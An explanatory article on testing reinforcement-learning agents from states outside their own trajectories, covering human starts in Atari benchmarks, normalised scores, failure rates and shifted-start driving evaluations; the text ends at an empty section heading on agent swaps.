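# Testing reinforcement-learning agents from states outside their own trajectories: human starts, agent swaps and perturbed rollouts

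## What does it mean to test an agent off its own trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by running it in its training environment, from the same starting point as in training, and averaging the reward it collects. A high average shows that the agent can do the task from that starting point, but it shows much less about what the agent would do elsewhere in the environment. Some researchers therefore test agents from other states, which they obtain in three ways. A human start is a state from a person's recorded play. An agent swap puts the agent into a state midway through another trained agent's run. In a perturbed rollout, the researcher inserts random actions into the agent's own run, and the agent continues from the resulting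 state. The trained agent being evaluated is the test agent, the person or other agent whose play supplies the states is the source agent, and the state in which the test agent takes control is the start state.

### The basic terms, on a small grid

The usual mathematical description of such an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) also includes in the definition a start-state distribution, which gives the probability that a run begins in each state. An off-trajectory test replaces only this distribution.

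A piece moves on a grid of five columns and five rows, a simpler version of the one in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018). It starts on the middle square of the left-hand column, written (1, 3) for column 1, row 3. Each move takes it one column to the right, either straight ahead, up one row or down one row, and it cannot leave the grid. The run ends after four moves, when the piece reaches the last column. The reward is 1 if it ends on the goal, the middle square of that column (5, 3), and 0 otherwise.

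A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Suppose one agent, the reciter, plays "straight" four times wherever the piece is, while another, the steerer, checks the piece's row and heads for row 3. A trajectory is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards in one run, and the return is the sum of those rewards. From the usual start, both agents produce the same trajectory and a return of 1.

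The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state onwards. With the piece on (3, 4) and two moves left, the steerer goes down, then straight, and wins, so the square has value 1 under its policy. The reciter goes straight twice and ends one row too high, so the same square has value 0 under its policy. Runs from the usual start could not distinguish the two agents, however many were made.

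Most algorithms also multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, the formula in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) gives a reward on the fourth move a weight of 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start. We can leave discounting out of the grid example, but we can't leave it out entirely when we discuss the later measures.

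### Why the usual score says little

In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples, researchers can hold some examples back for testing. This works less well in reinforcement learning, because the agent produces its own training data by acting, and as its policy settles it visits some states constantly and others hardly at all. Witty and colleagues reject holding out part of the agent's collected experience as a test, because this would measure how well the agent uses the data it has, but not which data its exploration brought in. An agent could pass while coping with only a very small part of the environment. On the grid, an agent that settles early on the middle row can play thousands of runs and learn almost nothing about row 4. It may even come to rely on regularities that hold only while it keeps to its own path, an effect called policy confounding.

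Determinism makes the problem worse. Atari 2600 games are a standard test bed for reinforcement learning, and the console had no source of randomness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that, in the software through which agents play these games, each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) add in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* that the emulator fills its memory at start-up from a seed derived from the system clock, so the determinism holds for a given seed.

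Machado and colleagues tested how far memory alone can go in deterministic games by running an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores every history of play it has tried in a tree and follows the best one found so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. It cannot apply what it learns in one history to another. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for a deep Q-network (DQN), a widely used agent that estimates the value of each action with a neural network. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 against DQN's 673. It did much worse than DQN in Freeway, with 1.1 against 32.2, and in Beam Rider, with 1,132 against 4,687. In an earlier evaluation with a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high score in a deterministic game therefore does not rule out memorisation, even though memorisation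 does poorly in some games.

The usual remedy in Atari is the no-op start. Before the agent takes control, the tester sends the game a random number of "do nothing" commands, usually between 0 and 30. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) explain in *Go-Explore* that most Atari games run on a timer that determines where hazards and enemies are. Changing the number of idle steps therefore changes the game's state slightly, and a single memorised sequence of actions no longer works.

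Starting each game with up to 30 idle steps is a weak remedy. Counting zero, there are only 31 possible starts, and the game is as deterministic as before once the idling ends, so an agent could in principle memorise one sequence for each start. Giacobbe and Kroening made use of this determinism. With deterministic agents and 30 no-op starts, thirty runs per game covered everything that could happen in their set-up. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well with idle starts, and that in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. They would have no effect in the grid either, since the piece would stay on (1, 3) and the reciter would still win.

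No-op starts can reveal little about an agent's robustness. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent with the help of one recorded game. The recording scored 71,500 points and the agent 74,500. After 0 to 30 no-ops, most of the agent's runs still at least matched the recording. Under sticky actions, where the environment repeats the previous action with a fixed probability at each step, its average score fell to 10,000. Some of that drop is due to the game being harder, because human scores fall too, though by less according to Salimans and Chen's informal observation.

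### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues classify the states where a test could begin by how likely play is to enter them. Let α be a small positive probability. A state is on-policy if the trained agent, following its own policy from the usual start, enters it with probability greater than α. A state is reachable if at least one possible policy enters it with probability greater than α. Off-policy states are reachable but not on-policy. Unreachable states are those that no policy enters with probability greater than α, but from which the game could still continue because the transition function covers them. A screen of random pixels does not count as an unreachable state of an Atari game because it is not a state of the game.

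For the reciter and the steerer alike, the grid divides as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy (lost) | off-policy (run over) |
| Row 4 | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy (run over) |
| Row 3 | on-policy (start) | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy (goal) |
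| Row 2 | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy (run over) |
| Row 1 | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy (lost) | off-policy (run over) |

Five squares are on-policy, fourteen off-policy and six unreachable. Whether play can reach a square has little to do with how hard it is to win from there. Any sensible player would win from the unreachable square (1, 5), where the piece has four moves to come down two rows, but nobody could win from the reachable square (4, 1), where it has one move to climb two rows. Lan and colleagues deal with this by testing only on "controllable" states, which they define as states that occur in some high-return trajectory, early enough to leave a set number of steps for the test. Of the fourteen off-policy squares, this definition excludes the two lost squares and the four where the run is over, leaving eight on which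 a failure would count against the agent.

The choice of α matters when behavior is partly random. Suppose the steerer picks a move at random 3% of the time. One random move in three goes up, so the piece enters (2, 4) in 1% of runs. For the same agent, that square is off-policy if α is 5% but on-policy if α is 0.1%. In a simulated robot, where joint angles vary continuously and the start carries a little random noise, the probability of any exact state is generally zero. The definition then can't distinguish on-policy from off-policy states until someone decides which nearby states to group together. Witty and colleagues specify α only as "close to 0", and they warn that it may be hard to measure how far a method for generating off-policy states departs from the agent's own policy.

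Witty and colleagues define a sense of generalisation for each set of states: repetition for on-policy states, interpolation for off-policy states and extrapolation for unreachable ones. Each requires the agent's prediction of its return to be within a small margin δ of its actual expected return, and that expected return to be within a small margin β of the best that any policy could achieve. For repetition, both conditions must hold in every on-policy state. Interpolation and extrapolation are stricter because the conditions must hold for every first action the agent might take, not only the one it would choose. No practical test checks every state and action, so researchers report averages over samples. The usual evaluation measures repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of the three.

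Human starts, agent swaps and perturbed rollouts all begin in states that a human or agent has reached by playing from the usual start. They can therefore test interpolation but not extrapolation to unreachable states. To create an unreachable state, the tester has to alter the environment, for instance by editing an enemy's position in the game's memory.

The definition of "off-policy" depends only on what the *final* policy visits, not on what the agent visited during training. The reciter may have visited all nineteen reachable squares early in training, and fourteen of them would still be off-policy. Witty and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that keeps a separate table entry for every square and visits every off-policy square often enough during training. It fully meets their standard for interpolation, although most observers would say that it does not generalise at all.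 They accept this because an evaluator may have the training environment but no record of the training runs. Success from an off-policy state may therefore only reflect memory of earlier training, while failure shows a gap in the agent's ability whether or not it once saw the state.

"Off-policy" has an older and more common use, which describes how an agent learns. In off-policy *learning*, an algorithm improves one policy using data from another, called the behaviour policy. Clark and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which the agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it after its policy has changed. DQN learns off-policy in this sense. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns on-policy, from data that its current policy has just produced. After training, both kinds of agent have on-policy and off-policy states. "An on-policy agent in an off-policy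 state" is therefore no contradiction, because "on-policy" describes how the agent learned and "off-policy" describes where the test begins.

### How to put an agent into a chosen state

A tester can place the test agent on (3, 4) in two ways. One is to begin at the usual start, replay a recorded sequence of actions, here "up, straight", and then hand over control. The other is to save the simulator's complete internal state when an earlier run is on that square, and load it later. *Go-Explore*, an algorithm that explores a game by repeatedly returning to promising states, can work either way, and Ecoffet and colleagues found that restoring saved states cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that the inner state of any simulator can be saved and restored. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability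 Testing* (2022) describes this formally as a free choice of start-state distribution.

Replaying recorded actions needs less from the simulator than restoring a saved state, and the recording proves that the state is reachable. But replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. Ecoffet and colleagues mention poker, where no sequence of actions reliably produces two aces. Differences in timing also cause problems. Atari agents commonly choose an action once every few frames, and the game repeats it in between. Salimans and Chen's agent acted at a different interval from their recording, which is partly why it generally couldn't reach the exact states of the recorded game when it played on from an earlier point. Restoring a saved state avoids this drift, but the simulator has to support it, and a physical robot can't be restored this way.

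A saved simulator state is not everything that the test agent needs, however. Four further things have to come along.

A single Atari frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so agents commonly receive the current frame together with earlier ones. In Witty and colleagues' experiments on the Atari game Amidar, the agent received three earlier frames. If the tester restores the game but fills those three slots with blanks or copies of the current frame, the motion in the agent's input is wrong or missing, and a bad move is then weak evidence about the agent. The tester can avoid this by saving the frames with the state or by replaying the last few steps before the agent takes over. With sticky actions, the tester also needs to save the previous action, since the environment may repeat it.

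A recurrent network carries an internal memory, the hidden state, from step to step. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, treats this memory as an additional input that needs a value when an episode begins. The simplest choice is zero. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) calls that choice naive and leaves open how an agent should set its memory when it acts without its training buffer. In a test that starts mid-game, a zero memory pairs the hidden state of a game's opening with a screen from its middle, a combination the agent may never have encountered. Salimans and Chen avoided this by feeding their network a fixed number of recorded steps from just before the takeover. Clark and colleagues discuss the same technique in training, where it is called burn-in, and note that too short a burn-in produces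 atypical hidden states. In an agent swap, even a long warm-up fills the test agent's memory with play that it would not have produced itself. Depending on what the tester wants to know, this may be part of the test or a flaw in it, and how the memory is set can change the result.

Episodes normally have a time limit, which is 1,000 steps in the robot simulations of Lan and colleagues. A test agent started from a state at step 900 would have 100 steps in which to fall over, compared with 900 from a state at step 100. The researchers therefore draw start states only from the part of a run that leaves every test the same number of steps. If the tester resets the clock instead, all agents get a full episode, but the results are no longer comparable with ordinary scores. If the agent can observe the clock, resetting it also changes the agent's input.

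A replay that starts from a different random seed than the recording may end in a different state without anyone noticing. When a test starts from a saved state instead, the results depend on whether that state includes the simulator's random number generator. If it does, every restart draws the same random numbers and a deterministic agent repeats the same run exactly, so ten repetitions give no more information than one. If it doesn't, repetitions add information, but two agents that start in the same state may face different random events.

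### What to measure after the takeover

The simplest measure is the return after takeover, which Witty and colleagues call total accumulated reward. It is the sum of the rewards from the start state to the end of the run, excluding points the source agent had already scored. Returns are hard to interpret on their own because start states differ in how much reward is still available. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not from a late start state. Similarly, a return of 0 is the best possible result from square (4, 1) but a failure from (3, 4). Returns are therefore good for comparing agents on the same set of start states, but a poor measure of how well any one agent did.

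One way to put a scale on them is to normalise the score between a random player and a human. With R for the agent's average score, R_r for that of a player who acts at random and R_h for that of a human, Giacobbe and Kroening use

normalised score = 100 × (R − R_r) / (R_h − R_r).

If the random player gets 200 points, the human 4,200 and the agent 3,200, the agent scores 75%. The measure is still used for Atari, for instance by Clark and colleagues. It is valid only if all three players played under the same conditions. Giacobbe and Kroening cut their episodes to five minutes while the human scores came from longer ones, and they say that their percentages are not comparable with other people's. Likewise, when episodes start mid-game, the random and human scores should come from those same starting states. Near the end of a game, a human may have hardly any points left to gain over a random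 player, so the denominator approaches zero and a trivial difference becomes a huge percentage.

For tasks such as walking, where the question is whether the robot stays up, Lan and colleagues prefer the failure rate, which is the share of start states from which the test agent fails within a set number of steps. In their robot simulations, failure means that the simulator ends the run early, as it does when the robot has fallen. They note that one could also define failure as an extremely low return. Across the eight fair off-policy squares of the grid, the reciter's failure rate is 100% and the steerer's is 0%.

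A failure rate needs a baseline, because some of the states may be ones from which any agent would be likely to fail. The baseline is the reference failure rate, which is the source agent's own failure rate when it continues from the same states. If the source agent continues safely from nearly all of them and the test agent fails from half, bad states don't explain the difference. The comparison does favour the source agent, because the states come from its own trajectories. It shows that the task was possible from those states, but not that it was equally easy for both agents.

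The last measure is the value estimate error. Many agents estimate the value of their current state as part of choosing an action, and the error is this estimate minus the average return the agent then obtains from that state. The reciter collects 0 from (3, 4), so if it estimates a value of 1 there, the error is +1, an overestimate. Witty and colleagues value the measure because it works even in states where no reward is left to win, because the accurate estimate there is 0 whatever the agent does. But a small error doesn't show that the agent plays well. A reciter that predicted 0 on (3, 4) would have no error and still lose, so the error needs to be reported with the return.

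The agent's estimate and the obtained return must also be in the same units before one is subtracted from the other. Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents commonly learn to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, while researchers score them on the undiscounted sum. Many agents also train on simplified rewards, for instance counting every gain as 1 whatever its size. A tester who subtracts the raw game score from such an agent's estimate will find a large underestimate caused by the mismatch in units. To avoid this, the tester has to apply the same discounting and simplification to the obtained return before subtracting.

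## How do human starts work, and what have they shown?

Human starts use a person as the source agent. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) introduced them to Atari research in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly about speeding up training. Their agent, Gorila, is a version of DQN that runs on many machines, with 100 copies playing at once and training a shared network. Because the Atari emulator is deterministic, Nair and colleagues wanted to know how well an agent would do in states it might not have trained on.

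### The protocol

For each of 49 games, Nair and colleagues randomly picked 100 starting points from a professional player's recorded play. The agent plays once from each starting point until the game ends or the clock reaches 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes at 60 frames per second. The clock includes the human's part of the game, so if the human had already played for five minutes, the agent has at most 25 minutes. Each run's score counts only what the agent earns itself, and the agent's result for the game is the average score over the 100 runs.

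They then normalised this average between the scores of a random player, which started from the same states as the agents, and a professional human. The human scores also differ between the two tests. In Amidar, for instance, the human score is 1,540 points from human starts and 1,676 from no-op starts. Nair and colleagues don't explain how they measured a human's score from a mid-game state.

Their no-op test gave each agent 30 games of at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes, each. An agent can play up to six times as long from a human start, so the two tests differ in more than their start states. This complicates almost every comparison between them.

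### Gorila against DQN

Nair and colleagues compared Gorila, after up to six days of training, with a DQN agent that had trained for 12 to 14 days on a single GPU. Gorila scored higher in 31 of the 49 games from no-op starts. From human starts, it scored higher in those 31 games and in ten more where DQN had led. In Gopher, for example, DQN led 8,520 to 5,279 from no-op starts but trailed 2,732 to 4,373 from human starts.

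Nair and colleagues read this as a sign that Gorila generalises better to unfamiliar states, and suggest that its 100 parallel players may have seen many more states during training. This is plausible, but some of the ten reversals are weak evidence for it. In Pong, Gorila won by only 16.7 to 16.2. In Asteroids it won by 934 to 697, but a random player got 877, so Gorila was only slightly better than random play and DQN was worse. Gorila's own scores also fell a lot. In Alien it dropped from 36% of the human level to 11%, and it overtook DQN only because DQN dropped further, from 43% to 7%.

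The longer time limit is another possible explanation. An agent that scores quickly but dies early can lead after five minutes and trail after thirty, wherever the game starts. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that in easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. Gorila scored 100,069 in Atlantis from no-op starts and 629,167 from human starts, 6.3 times as much. The longer limit is a more plausible cause of that rise than generalisation. Nair and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also running the no-op test for 30 minutes, but they report no such run.

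The time limit can badly distort scores on single games while barely changing the median. Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow, a later agent that combines six improvements to DQN, with human world records. Its median score across the games was 2.35% of the record level with a five-minute limit and 2.61% with a thirty-minute limit.

### What moves the percentages

A normalised score can change because the agent plays differently or because the random and human reference scores change. Four games from Nair and colleagues' results show how much this matters. All agent scores in this table are DQN's.

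| Game | Start | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | no-op | 5.8 | 1,675.8 | 739.5 | 43.9% |
| Amidar | human | 11.8 | 1,540.4 | 133.4 | 7.95% |
| Wizard of Wor | no-op | 563.5 | 4,756.5 | 3,393.3 | 67.5% |
| Wizard of Wor | human | 804.0 | 4,556.0 | 246.0 | −14.9% |
| Robotank | no-op | 2.2 | 11.9 | 51.6 | 509% |
| Robotank | human | 2.4 | 8.9 | 58.5 | 863% |
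| Beam Rider | no-op | 363.9 | 5,774.7 | 6,845.9 | 120% |
| Beam Rider | human | 254.6 | 14,961.0 | 8,672.4 | 57% |

Amidar is a maze game in which the player covers the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. The two percentages come from

no-op starts: 100 × (739.5 − 5.8) / (1,675.8 − 5.8) = 43.9%

human starts: 100 × (133.4 − 11.8) / (1,540.4 − 11.8) = 7.95%

The denominators are nearly the same, so the fall comes almost entirely from DQN's own score, which dropped by 82% while the human's dropped by 8%. There were still plenty of points to win from these states, but DQN failed to win them even with a longer time limit than before. Witty and colleagues later used human starts on the same game.

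The result is worse in Wizard of Wor, where DQN reached two-thirds of the human level from no-op starts but less than a third of a random player's score from human starts. In those states, what it had learned was harmful, or at least less useful than acting at random.

In Robotank the percentage rises from 509% to 863%, mostly because the human did worse. DQN's raw score rose by only 13%, while the gap between the human and random scores, which is the denominator, shrank from 9.7 points to 6.5. With the old gap, DQN's 58.5 points would have come to 578%, so about four-fifths of the increase comes from the smaller gap.

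In Beam Rider, by contrast, DQN scored 27% more points from human starts, but its human-normalized percentage halved because the human score rose from 5,775 to 14,961, probably because the human also had longer to play. The lower percentage is therefore not evidence that DQN copes badly with unfamiliar states in Beam Rider. Human scores also roughly doubled or more in Seaquest, Enduro and Asteroids.

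Even so, DQN was much worse at continuing a person's game than at playing its own. Its raw score was lower from human starts in 43 of the 49 games, despite the longer limit, and fell by more than half in 22. The human's score changed by less than 15% in over 30 games, so the available points had not generally been used up by the time DQN took over.

### Double DQN and later Atari agents

The test soon became a way of ranking new algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) tried to correct DQN's known tendency to overestimate action values. DQN learns from the highest of several estimated values, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Their agent, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the action and a second to estimate its value, so an error in one is less likely to be repeated in the other.

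"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" used human starts to check whether agents had merely memorised a sequence of actions. From no-op starts, the median normalised score over 49 games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN. From human starts, DQN's median was 47.5% and its mean 122.0%, while Double DQN's median was 88.4% and its mean 273.1%. A tuned version of Double DQN reached a median of 116.7% and a mean of 475.2%. The tuning included making fewer random moves in both training and testing, so its lead over the untuned version isn't all due to better learning.

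Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that Double DQN appears more robust and that its solutions don't exploit the determinism of the games. The medians support the first claim, since Double DQN kept about three-quarters of its median score when the test changed from no-op starts to human starts, while DQN kept about half. The second claim is too strong for some games. In Wizard of Wor, untuned Double DQN scored 5,204 points from no-op starts, beating the human, but 155 from human starts, where a random player scored 804. One would expect this pattern from an agent that depends on its usual path, although it doesn't prove that the agent had memorised anything.

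The means need more caution than the medians. In Video Pinball, the human got 15,641 points from human starts and the random player got 20,452. The denominator, human minus random, is therefore negative, and an agent that beats both players should get a negative percentage. Van Hasselt and colleagues list the tuned agent at +7,221%, so they must have ignored the sign. Without this game, the tuned agent's mean falls from 475% to about 335% over the other 48 games.

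In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) used human starts as their main measure of performance, to rule out memorised play. Their method has the agent learn more often from past moments whose outcomes it predicted badly. Adding it to DQN raised the median score from 48% to 106% over 49 games, and adding it to tuned Double DQN raised the median from 111% to as much as 128% over 57 games. They, too, warn that Video Pinball dominates the mean.

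By 2018 scores were much higher, but the gap between the two tests remained. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) report both tests for agents including Ape-X DQN, which like Gorila has many copies playing at once, and their own Ape-X DQfD, which also learns from recordings of an expert human. In the table below, the first three rows come from van Hasselt and colleagues and the rest from Pohlen and colleagues.

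| Agent | Games | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 49 | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 49 | 114.7% | 88.4% |
| Rainbow | 57 | 231% | 153% |
| Ape-X DQN | 57 | 434% | 358% |
| Ape-X DQfD | 42 | 339% | 302% |
| Ape-X DQfD, deeper network | 42 | 702% | 547% |

Every agent has a lower median score from human starts than from the usual start. Unequal time limits probably don't explain Rainbow's drop, since Toromanoff and colleagues report that its standard evaluation also had a 30-minute limit. But the later agents still do far better from human starts than DQN did from the usual start, so they have plainly learned more than one sequence of moves per game.

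The evidence is mixed on whether learning from human play helps an agent take over a human's game. On the same 42 games, Ape-X DQfD's median from human starts was 89% of its no-op median, compared with 84% for Ape-X DQN, which had no human recordings. With the deeper network, Ape-X DQfD's figure was 78%. When typical scores are several times the human level, the median is also a poor way to find the states where an agent breaks down, because an agent could fail completely from ten of the 100 starts in every game and still have a median far above 100%.

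None of these papers reports the scores for each starting state. They use human starts to decide which algorithm is better, and an average over 100 starts is enough for that. The individual runs would be more useful than the average for finding out where an agent fails.

### What human starts cost, and which states they miss

The main practical drawback of human starts is the human time they take. Someone has to play every game well enough to reach interesting states, and each new environment requires new recordings. Nair and colleagues don't report how many hours this took for their 49 games. The first user does most of this work, because any laboratory that has the saved states can test any number of agents on them.

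Human starts also require a task that a person can control. People can play Atari games with a joystick and a screen, but a simulated robot that needs a force for every joint many times per second has no natural human controls. The tester could build an interface that turns simple commands into joint forces, but the interface would determine much of the robot's movement, and therefore which states the test covers.

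The 100 start states are also less varied than 100 independent samples would be. Nair and colleagues sampled them from one professional's play, and van Hasselt and colleagues describe theirs as coming from a human expert's "trajectory" in each game. Two states a few seconds apart have the same level, the same number of lives and often the same enemies, so an agent that fails from one will probably fail from the other. Statisticians estimate the effect of such clustering by dividing the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If the 100 states came from five playthroughs with 20 states each, and ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 4.8, and the 100 runs would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. Sampling fewer states from each of more playthroughs would increase the information from 100 runs.

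Starts recorded from a single player also reflect that player's habits and skill. A cautious player's recordings lack states in which several enemies are close, and a player who always clears a maze from the left never supplies one that is half cleared from the right. Toromanoff and colleagues found that human world records have a median of about 4,400% on the usual normalised scale, so the usual "human level" is far below the best human play. Recordings by a player at that level may contain few states from the late stages of a game, which a strong agent reaches routinely.

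People may also play for something other than points. Machado and colleagues observe that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the aim of the game. A person trying to finish the level will rarely visit the states around such a loop, and the agent may never visit the states near the end of the level. Human starts will then show that the agent can't finish the level, which is useful to know if the designers wanted it to, but they will be a poor measure of how reliably it collects points.

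The protocol also has no check on whether a human start is off-policy for the agent being tested. Nair and colleagues say only that the agent "may not have trained on" these states. In a game with few options, the agent may pass through mostly the same states as the person. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, DQN scored 102% from no-op starts and 101% from human starts. DQN may generalise well there, or the human starts may resemble states it had already visited. To find out which, a tester would have to compare the human starts with states from the agent's own runs.

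### Machado and colleagues' objections

Machado and colleagues considered human starts in 2017 when they were looking for a standard Atari test. They say the method lets a tester evaluate an agent in very different situations. But they object that the game is still deterministic after the start, that methods like the Brute still perform well, and that it is hard to find start states that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias.

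The objection about the Brute depends on which states the agent trains from. If the Brute has trained only from the usual start, its tree of past histories has no entry for one that a human produced, so it is stuck like the reciter on square (3, 4) of the grid. If it can train from the same 100 states, however, it can build a tree for each and do well on all of them. The objection holds when agents are scored during training, under the same conditions in which they learn, as Machado and colleagues want. It is much weaker against Nair and colleagues' protocol, in which agents meet the human states only during evaluation. Machado and colleagues' own experiments test the Brute with sticky actions, not human starts.

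Keeping the test states out of training takes some care. Nair and colleagues evaluated each agent periodically during training and kept the best version for the final test. If they used the same 100 states to choose the version and to test it, the final scores will be slightly too high, because the version was chosen partly for happening to do well from those states. A second set of human starts, used only for the final test, would solve this. If an agent trains from human checkpoints, as Salimans and Chen's did, the recordings used for testing should at least come from other playthroughs.

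Human starts can't detect whether an agent depends on exact timing, which is a different weakness from the one they test for. The game is deterministic after the agent takes over from the human, so the agent can still carry out a perfectly timed trick. Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert, where such timing lets an agent exploit a bug. They instead recommend sticky actions, which can detect this dependence but begin from the agent's usual start rather than the middle of someone else's game. The two tests could easily be combined by starting from a human state and then making the actions sticky.

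Nair and colleagues' Pong scores show the bias that late starts can introduce. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's. A random player lost by 20.7 from no-op starts but by only 18.0 from human starts, presumably because part of the game was already over. DQN's lead fell from 18.9 to 16.2, and not all of that drop should be treated as worse play. The scores also aren't comparable with those of a laboratory that uses different start states, and a start near the end of a game will usually affect the average less than one near the beginning. A tester could reduce this last problem by normalising each start state separately, but the percentages would be unstable where little is left to win.

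Nair and colleagues chose the states at random, which removes the researcher's influence over which moments of a recording become tests. The researcher still chooses the player, and can report that choice but can't make it neutral. This weakness seems tolerable when researchers use human starts alongside other tests, but it is a good reason not to make them the only standard.

Atari researchers who set out to standardise their tests moved away from human starts. The benchmark that Toromanoff and colleagues proposed in 2019 has none. It starts every game from the same state and follows Machado and colleagues in using sticky actions.

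### Driving tests that begin from human logs

Driving researchers already have the human data this method needs. Test vehicles record hours of human driving with cameras and other sensors, and researchers can start a test from any moment in these logs. But if the program being tested steers half a metre to the left of where the human drove, the log contains no camera images from that position.

Researchers usually deal with this in one of two ways. In open-loop evaluation, the program receives the recorded images and proposes a path, which the tester compares with the human's path or checks for collisions. The program never has to continue from its own mistakes. In closed-loop evaluation, the program drives in a simulator and has to continue from wherever its actions take it, but realistic camera images are slow to produce at every step.

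*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in between. It evaluates planners, programs that choose the car's path, in two stages. In the first, the planner receives a real moment from a log of human driving and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation carries out this path without letting the planner correct it, scores it and records where the car ends up.

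In the second stage, the planner starts again from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are spaced every half metre up to 2 metres to either side, and every 5 metres along the road within the range the car could reach by braking or accelerating. Cao and colleagues give each position a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from similar human drives. They discard positions where the car would already be breaking a rule, for instance by being off the road. The camera images come from a neural reconstruction of the scene, and they can be made before anyone tests a planner because the positions depend only on the human's log.

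The planner's score in the second stage is a weighted average over these start states. For a start at distance d from the place where the planner's own first path ended, the weight is

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1 as the default,

divided by the sum of all the weights. The final score is the product of the two stages. If distances are in metres, a start half a metre from the planner's own endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one exactly on it, and a start one metre away gets less than 1%.

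This weighting gives the test a different purpose from the Atari version. Nair and colleagues wanted to know what an agent does in states it might never have seen. Cao and colleagues use the human log to generate many possible states, then give most weight to those the planner was about to enter anyway, so that it doesn't lose points for failing in situations it would hardly ever reach. The final score is therefore closer to a low-compute estimate of performance in ordinary closed-loop driving than to a test of off-policy states.

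The method estimates closed-loop results fairly well. Cao and colleagues compared its scores with eight-second closed-loop simulations for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 when the method used only one stage. Planners made an average of 13 decisions per scenario, compared with 80 in the closed-loop simulator. This saving doesn't account for preparing the images, which takes one to two hours of computing per scene. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

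The separate results for the two stages are more informative about unfamiliar starts. Latent TransFuser, a camera-based planner, scored 62.3 on the original images and 44.2 from the shifted starts, which used artificial images. To check whether the artificial images caused the drop, Cao and colleagues also tested the planner on artificial versions of the original views, where it scored 61.0. The artificial images therefore account for about 1 point of the loss and the new start states for about 17.

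Some of those 17 points may reflect harder situations rather than a weakness of this planner. A rule-based planner called PDM-Closed, which receives the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, also did worse from the shifted starts. On a leaderboard of difficult scenes, as of March 2026, its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 98.8 to 90.6, slightly less than Latent TransFuser's fall from 79.5 to 70.2. In lane keeping, though, Latent TransFuser dropped from 94.2 to 45.4. There is no direct human baseline for the shifted starts, because nobody recorded a human continuing from them. The scoring also forgives any rule violation that the human committed in the same scene, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge can hide real failures.

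Researchers also use shifted human logs for training. *SimScale* (2025) describes a method that moves the car off its recorded path, keeps the change close to ordinary human driving, and starts a new training example from the resulting position. On the same leaderboard, SimScale scored 94.2 for staying on the drivable area from the shifted starts, the highest of the eleven planners listed. Training on shifted starts may have contributed to that score, though the planners differ in many other ways. When a planner has been trained this way, a good result from shifted starts no longer shows that it can handle a kind of state absent from its training.

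Recordings no longer have to come from specially equipped cars. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructs scenes from ordinary dashcam videos, so that a planner can take over in a simulator where a member of the public was driving. An error in the reconstruction could put a car or a kerb in the wrong place and make even a good planner fail. *Dash2Sim* therefore scores the human drive recovered from the video against the reconstructed objects and an independent map, and 2,201 scenes from 17 cities scored above 90. This check shows that at least one driver could get through the scene, so it serves roughly the same purpose as the reference failure rate in an agent swap.

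## How do agent swaps work, and how often do agents fail after taking over?

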